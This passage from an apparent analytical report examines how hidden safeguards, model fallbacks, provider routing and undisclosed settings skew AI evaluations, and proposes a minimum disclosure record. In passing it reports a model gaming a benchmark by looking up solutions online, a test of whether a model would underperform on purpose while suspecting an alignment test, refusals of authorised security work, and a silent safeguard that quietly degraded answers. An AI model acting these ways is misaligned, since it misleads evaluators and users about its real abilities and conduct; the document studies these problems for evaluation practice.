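Anthropic said it hid the restriction so that it could release the model sooner with few false positives. According to the statement that Willison (2026) quotes, a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can be narrower. This argument has some force, because automated jailbreak searches try many prompts and adjust based on which ones get blocked, and a slightly worse answer gives them much less information than a block. The trade-off was also real, since Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the visible version might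 wrongly flag more requests.

But users can't report false positives they can't see. After the change, a commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the maths in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. Under the silent system, a safety researcher in the same position would have had no reason to complain, and Anthropic would have had less information for improving the classifier.

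Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that Claude should either do its best or make clear that it isn't doing so. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the silent safeguard plausibly made the deployed system do the opposite. It concludes that promises about what a company trains a model to do can't guarantee how the product behaves. It also argues that a company could use the same technique to make an honest model less honest on one topic, or for one group of users, and could quickly switch it off again, and that governments could press companies to use it.

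Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. It also suggests a "system spec" that covers the whole deployed system as well as the model. It concedes that such pledges offer rather weak protection until third parties can verify them. Pledges also wouldn't address bugs like those of 2025, but a written pledge would give employees a clear standard for reporting violations, which they lack if the company has promised nothing about inference.

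### When another model answers

The visible safeguards can also distort a test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, which finished the task. The 84.3% therefore partly reflects the ability of an older model, not just that of Fable 5's weights.

The gap would be larger without the fallback. If the flagged trials had scored zero and the other 79.1% had matched Mythos 5's average of 88.0%, the overall score would have been 69.6%. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, but its API returns a refusal by default. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero and then looks the same as a real failure. Inspect can instead stop with an error or ask Anthropic's API to use a fallback. On Bedrock,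 Inspect shows a warning and ignores the fallback setting, and this alone can make the same script produce different scores on Bedrock and Anthropic's API.

API users can see when this happens. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a response names the model that produced it, and that a refusal by a classifier usually comes with a category such as "cyber" or "frontier_llm". Three details could still mislead an evaluator:

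- **Scratchpads.** A prompt that tells the model to write its reasoning in a scratchpad before answering can trigger a refusal, because Anthropic tries to stop people from extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Evaluators who use such prompts to look for deceptive plans could mistake this for caution about the task.
- **Repeated requests.** After a fallback, the API remembers the start of the conversation for about an hour and can send later requests that match it straight to the fallback model. Ten samples of one prompt might therefore include one attempt by Fable 5 and nine replies from Opus.
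- **Missing markers.** Replies that go straight to the fallback model don't contain the usual marker for a switch. A script that counts only those markers would miss them, so it has to check the model name as well.

OpenAI has also sent sensitive requests to another model. In a February post, *Ask HN* (2026), a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the response. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a safeguard that is the likely cause. When classifiers detect signs of suspicious hacking activity, Codex sends the whole request to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. By April, users saw a notice when this happened.

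For the API, by contrast, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access, after which requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. A hacking evaluation could easily look like suspicious activity. If the evaluator lost access halfway through, the remaining tasks would fail regardless of their content, and a script that scored errors as zero would make the model look weaker. The account's history and the order of the tests are therefore part of the configuration.

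### One Claude model through different routes

In 2026, two users found that Claude models responded differently depending on the service used to access them, and no announced safeguard explains the differences. One user sent the same prompt to a Claude model through Bedrock and through Anthropic's API. The replies through Bedrock were always correct, while those through the API were correct about 70% of the time. The other user got stray words such as "pigeons" in replies from Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter, even with Anthropic as the provider, but not when using Anthropic's API directly.

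These were small, informal tests, and nobody has established the causes. Luck probably doesn't explain the first result if that test included at least ten replies per route, since a model that is right 70% of the time gets ten in a row right only 3% of the time. The routes may have used different sampling settings, and the prompt came from an experiment that was sensitive to those settings, according to its write-up. Hardware is another possible cause, since Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and two of the 2025 bugs affected only one of them. OpenRouter could also have altered the request on its way to Anthropic.

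The user who tested Bedrock considered the difference fairly unimportant. A single prompt can't show whether refusals differ between routes, but the difference is a good reason not to switch routes during a study.

### What an outsider can detect

How much an evaluator can find out depends less on how large a change is than on whether the developer marks it in the response:

| Change | Example | What an outside evaluator can see |
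| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental fault | Anthropic's bugs in 2025 | Strange text or a large drop, but rarely a small one |
| Safeguard marked in the response | Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 | Each case, if the script logs the model name and stop reason |
| Safeguard announced but not marked | Fable 5's first version | That it exists, but not which replies it changed |
| Unannounced change | Forethought's hypothetical model that is less honest on one topic | At most an unexplained difference between dates, accounts or routes |

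The usual way to look for faults is to resend a fixed set of requests and compare the scores, but this detects only large faults. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 70% of tasks and fails whenever a request goes to the wrong server. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 11 points, and about 140 requests per run are enough to distinguish that drop from chance. If 0.8% are misrouted, the score falls by about half a point, and each run would need more than 50,000 requests to detect the drop.

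A targeted change is even harder to find, because the fixed set has to include requests that trigger it. An evaluator who suspected one could present the same programming problem twice, once as part of training a language model and once as part of forecasting the weather. A large gap in results would suggest that something reacts to the topic, but the model's own training could also be the cause. Token-DiFR needs a trusted copy of the model, and the closest thing to one for Fable 5 was Mythos 5, which only Anthropic, its vetted partners and some invited testers could use.

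## What evaluation reports would have to disclose

Readers can look for configuration artifacts only if evaluators report how they ran the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some of the best-known hacking scores in their system cards, which give results on Cybench, the 40 hacking challenges from the joint testing exercise. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) complains in *CTO* that the cards leave out the token and turn budget for each task, the scaffold and the sampling settings, so nobody else can reconstruct the scores.

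Both companies do disclose something. Anthropic reports that it ran Cybench with extended thinking. For the GPT-5 series, OpenAI gives its counting rule, pass@12 over 16 attempts, which estimates how often at least one of 12 attempts at a task would succeed. By the usual formula for any-of-k rates, a task that the model solved once in 16 attempts gets a score of

1 − C(15, 12) / C(16, 12) = 75%

and a task that it solved twice gets 95%. Mayoral-Vilches accepts such figures as legitimate upper bounds for judging risk, but objects that readers can't compare them with single-attempt scores.

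Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest in this argument because Alias Robotics, the company behind the paper, develops its own hacking models. Its largest model scored 56.1% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 29.2% when each had one attempt and five steps per subtask. With three attempts and hundreds of steps, the strongest models solved more than 80% of whole challenges. Results from a small, fully disclosed budget are easy to reproduce, but they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

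Disclosure can also vary from one test to another. To test o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory methods, from multiple choice to open answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a change that outsiders can't follow without good documentation. For Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic published the share of Terminal-Bench trials that an older model had finished, so readers could tell that the score wasn't all Fable 5's own.

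### Who has to disclose what

Most of the existing guidance is voluntary. The US standards agency NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary advice, mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NAAIMES was still citing that first draft in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", has since asked for comments on a separate draft about uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task.

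NIST AI 800-2 focuses on what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to broaden the final version and treat reliability as a separate objective. The Box Commons asked in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that behavioral safety become a separate area of evaluation.

NAAIMES, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, based its guidance partly on NIST's draft. It advises evaluators to document and justify the sampling settings, and to report the reasoning effort, the provider and whether safeguards were on. But the guidance formally excludes refusal, agent and propensity tests. Evaluators could still use the same list for refusal tests, but they aren't expected to.

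McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still run a bad test. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common file format for results, in which each record describes one evaluation run. The format has separate fields for sampling settings because leaderboards often leave them out.

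The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the closest link to a law, because companies that choose to sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The reproducibility requirement is the best argument for making companies disclose inference settings, because nobody can repeat a test without them. But a company and a regulator could disagree about whether it requires disclosing, say, the version of the serving engine.

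OpenAI addresses its list to outside evaluators and lets them leave out details for reasons of security or confidentiality.

| Document | Who has to follow it | Settings covered | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Nobody | Inference settings and scaffolds, according to NAAIMES | Focuses on capabilities |
| NAAIMES guidance | Nobody | Model version, temperature, top-p, top-k, effort, number of trials, provider, known serving details, safeguards | Excludes refusal, agent and propensity tests |
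| STREAM | Nobody | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods, number of runs | Covers only chemical and biological benchmarks |
| *Every Eval Ever* | People who use the format | Hosted platform or local engine, temperature, number of samples, stop sequences | Individual replies are optional |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Whatever reproducibility requires | Companies can decline to sign |
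| OpenAI's playbook | Nobody | Model, effort, tools, scaffold, safeguards, turns, tokens, retries, time, cost | Omits sampling settings, provider and precision |

OpenAI's list covers the budget and scaffold that Mayoral-Vilches found missing, and NAAIMES's list covers the sampling settings. If Mayoral-Vilches describes the GPT-5 cards correctly, OpenAI omitted details from them that it now wants outside evaluators to report, although at least some of the cards are older than OpenAI's list.

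OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how many samples in a capability test were spoiled by refusals, but it doesn't ask for a count of truncated or blank replies.

### A minimum record

The record below combines these lists with the faults from earlier cases. It is short enough to fit on one page.

| Field | What to record | Case it would have helped to expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and date | Full version name, first and last day of the run | Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 |
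| Provider and routing | Provider and model named in every response | Unreadable reasoning from DeepSeek R1 |
| Precision and engine | Precision label and engine version, or "unknown" | The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B; Azure's old version of vLLM |
| System prompt and scaffold | Full text that reaches each call, tools, internet access | Shutdown resistance; answer options lost in map-reduce |
| Safeguards | Filters on or off, share of requests blocked or passed to another model | Claude Fable 5's fallback |
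| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties and stop sequences, including defaults | Models E and F in the joint exercise |
| Samples per item | Number of replies and the rule for combining them | DrugAgent's 50% and 72% |
| Response limit and task budget | Tokens per reply; tokens, turns and time per task | UK AISI's hacking tasks |
| Reasoning effort | Level requested and average reasoning tokens used | gpt-oss-120b on split requests |
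| Truncation and errors | Share of replies that hit a limit or returned an error | Singapore's first maths score |
| Blank replies | How many there were and how the score counts them | Gemini with a cap on its thinking |

Evaluators should fill in every field, even if only with "unknown" or "withheld". An empty field could mean that they used the default, didn't know the value or didn't want to reveal it. Writing "default" isn't enough, because defaults change, as the default effort level did between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

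If a model grades the replies, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to identify it, describe any changes to it and state whether they compared it with human graders. The report should also give the grading model's response limit, since grading models can run out of tokens too.

### One Cybench run as an example

Mayoral-Vilches published a table of settings for the paper's Cybench runs. For alias3-micro, a small model from Alias Robotics, the table includes most of what an evaluation report would have to disclose. The test divides the 40 challenges into 171 subtasks and reveals the correct answer after each one. The model solved 36 subtasks, or 21.1%.

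| Field | Entry for alias3-micro |
| --- | --- |
| Model and date | alias3-micro, with open weights; the settings table has no run date |
| Provider and routing | Run locally, without a router |
| Precision and engine | 16-bit, SGLang; the settings table has no version number |
| System prompt and scaffold | Cybench's SimpleAgent with a command line, the same for every model |
| Safeguards | No filter outside the model, which can still refuse |
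| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, presence penalty 1.5 |
| Samples per item | One attempt |
| Response limit and task budget | Five model calls per subtask; 200,000 input and 32,000 output tokens |
| Reasoning effort | Reasoning turned off by the test software |
| Truncation and errors | Not in the settings table |
| Blank replies | Wrong, because only an exact match scores |

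Another model in the comparison shows why the truncation rate matters. Kolibri-1, an open-weight model about 20 times larger, solved only nine subtasks (5.3%). Mayoral-Vilches checked the transcripts and found that it gave no answer within five steps on 117 of the 171 subtasks. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with more steps. The score also depended on the answer parser, since Cybench's original parser would have credited Kolibri-1 with four subtasks instead of nine. Mayoral-Vilches used the replacement parser for every model.

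The Opus 5.5 run covered 38 of the 40 challenges, but its score of 50 is out of all 171 subtasks, so those in the two missing challenges apparently count as failures. The protocol calls for no extended thinking, yet reasoning can't be turned off in Opus 5.5, so the report would have to state which effort level the run used. It would also have to give the refusal rate, because Mayoral-Vilches has seen frontier models stop partway through authorised security work, and each such refusal would look like a lack of skill.

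### Requested settings and actual settings

An evaluator can fill in the whole record truthfully and still be wrong about how the model ran. With Azure's first gpt-oss-120b endpoint, for example, an evaluator could have reported high reasoning effort when every request ran at medium. In the notation from the beginning, the resulting error is

S(m, c_actual, t) − S(m, c_requested, t)

For Azure's median score on the maths competition, that was probably about 80.0% − 93.3%, or −13.3 points.

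The record needs to include evidence of what happened as well as what the evaluator requested. The number of reasoning tokens shows whether a higher effort level had any effect, and the response often names the model and sometimes the provider. The stop reason shows whether a reply reached a limit. Temperature is harder to confirm because responses don't normally include it. To test it, an evaluator can send one open-ended prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0 and 20 times at 1. If the replies vary as much at 0 as at 1, the provider may be ignoring the setting.

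These disclosures would not stop a company that set out to deceive. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. An AI company could likewise fill in every field and still give evaluators a different system from the one its customers use. The record mainly protects against honest mistakes, which explain most of the faults in the earlier cases.

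### What further checks add

Transcripts can reveal problems that no list of settings would. The US testing centre at NIST built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and found that GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 Cybench tasks by looking up solutions online, which could have added up to 7.5 percentage points to its score. o3 had solved one task the same way. If the settings had listed internet access, readers would have known that this could happen, but they would have needed the transcripts to know that it did.

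OpenAI describes a case in which the logs made a good score less reassuring. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none from the comparison condition. It might therefore behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

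Complete logs also help if something goes wrong during a test. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists keeping and analysing evidence among ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

A sensitivity sweep, in which the evaluator reruns the test with different settings, shows how much an unknown or doubtful setting could affect the result. With s settings and v values of each, changing one setting at a time takes 1 + s(v − 1) runs, while testing every combination takes vˢ. For six settings with three values each, the first method takes 13 runs and the second takes 729. An evaluator who changes one setting at a time can add a few combinations to look for interactions between settings.

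A sweep can also give false reassurance if the provider ignores the setting, as Azure did. The evaluator has to confirm that a setting took effect before concluding that it doesn't matter.

Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model, as testers did for gpt-oss and Kimi K2, avoids this problem but requires the weights.

The information a rerun provides depends on who does it and when. A team that reruns its own script learns about random noise, but not about faults in the script, which would affect every run. Alias Robotics ran two versions of its small model three times each and got a difference of 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.8, so the six runs couldn't show which version was better.

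A second team that repeats an evaluation using only the published record also tests that record. If the two teams' scores differ by more than noise can explain, a field is probably missing or wrong, or one team has made a mistake. Mayoral-Vilches reports that outsiders have confirmed the 21.1% under the same protocol and offers the data from each run on request. The confirmation would be stronger if the outsiders published their logs.

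Rerunning an evaluation later can reveal changes in the model, the endpoint or the test software. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to different evaluation software and added tasks, it announced the change and retested models. Without those reruns, readers might have mistaken an effect of the new setup for progress between models.

### Cost and detail

Recording settings takes almost no work, because evaluation software can save most of them automatically. Repeated runs and sweeps account for most of the cost, which depends on the test. A refusal test with 400 requests and 2,000 tokens per reply costs about $0.14 per run at the lowest prices for gpt-oss-120b, so a 13-run sweep would cost less than $2. At the average price UK AISI paid for its hacking tasks, 13 full runs would cost about $46,000 per model.

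NAAIMES doesn't specify what evaluators with little money should do first. A sensible first step is to save the data that can't be recovered later. The prompt and requested temperature stay in the script, but the provider, model name, token count and stop reason of each reply are lost unless the software saves them. The next step would be to read a sample of failed or blank replies, which takes hours rather than thousands of dollars. Evaluators who can afford only a partial sweep should vary the setting most likely to change the conclusion, which is usually the task budget for a new agent and the system prompt for a refusal test.

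Too much detail can hide the important settings. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers often write model reports under commercial time pressure, and few readers will study dozens of fields for every benchmark. They offer a three-page template for this reason. A report can put the settings that most affect a score next to it, which takes little space (e.g. "62% with 50 million tokens per attempt"), and put the full record in an appendix and the logs in a separate file.

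### Secrecy and gaming

Some details could help attackers, most clearly a jailbreak that worked. A detailed account of how evaluators got a model to assist with a biological weapon could be worse. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is better than OpenAI's general exception for security and confidentiality, under which readers may learn only that something is missing. The independent party should also state whether it only read the details or checked them against the logs.

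Few of the fields in the minimum record are dangerous to publish. The temperature, the truncation rate and the treatment of blank replies are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. System prompts and scaffolds are more sensitive. If an evaluator withholds one, publishing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the text) would let an auditor confirm later that nobody had changed it.

Developers could also use disclosure to make a selected result look rigorous. Suppose a developer tries ten safety prompts that make no real difference, each on a new set of 400 harmful requests, and the true refusal rate is 70%. Each result has a standard error of 2.3 points. The highest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so a developer that published only the highest would typically report about 73.5%, and every setting in its record could still be correct.

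To guard against this, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators hold questions back from tuning and record the settings they tried and discarded. It also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that researchers agree on their experiments before they collect data. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer ran unreported tests before registering its plan. Tests are harder to manipulate when an independent evaluator runs them with requests the developer hasn't seen.

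### A shared research service

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by sharing a service that hosts models with fixed weights, engine, template and precision, logs every reply, and lets teams rerun old experiments. Such a service could also have provided the trusted copy of DeepSeek R1 that nostalgebraist lacked when comparing Targon with Novita.

A government or a large foundation could afford the hardware for a few open-weight models. At $2.50 an hour, the single H100 that gpt-oss-120b needs would cost about $22,000 a year. A model that needs eight H100s would cost about $175,000 a year, or less if the service loaded it only when someone needed it. Staff to check each new model would add to the cost.

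Teams that used one shared setup would also share its faults. If the service had run Kimi K2 on vLLM before the repairs, every team would have got the same wrong result, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The service would need to check each model before opening access. It would also need to keep the old version available after a repair, so that researchers could measure how much the fault had changed earlier results.

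Closed models are a bigger obstacle because their developers would have to keep old models running and freeze the software around them, including safeguards with weaknesses that attackers have since discovered. Limiting access to vetted researchers would reduce the security risk, but fewer people could check a result. Tests of products would still have to use the live endpoint, because a fixed copy may not match what customers currently get.

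NIST has instead launched a testing programme that keeps its test data secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will start with models that process both images and text. Secret questions make it harder for developers to train for the test, but they don't control how each model runs. A developer could enter a model with a larger token budget or higher reasoning effort than its customers get, so the programme would still need to publish a record of the settings used for every score.
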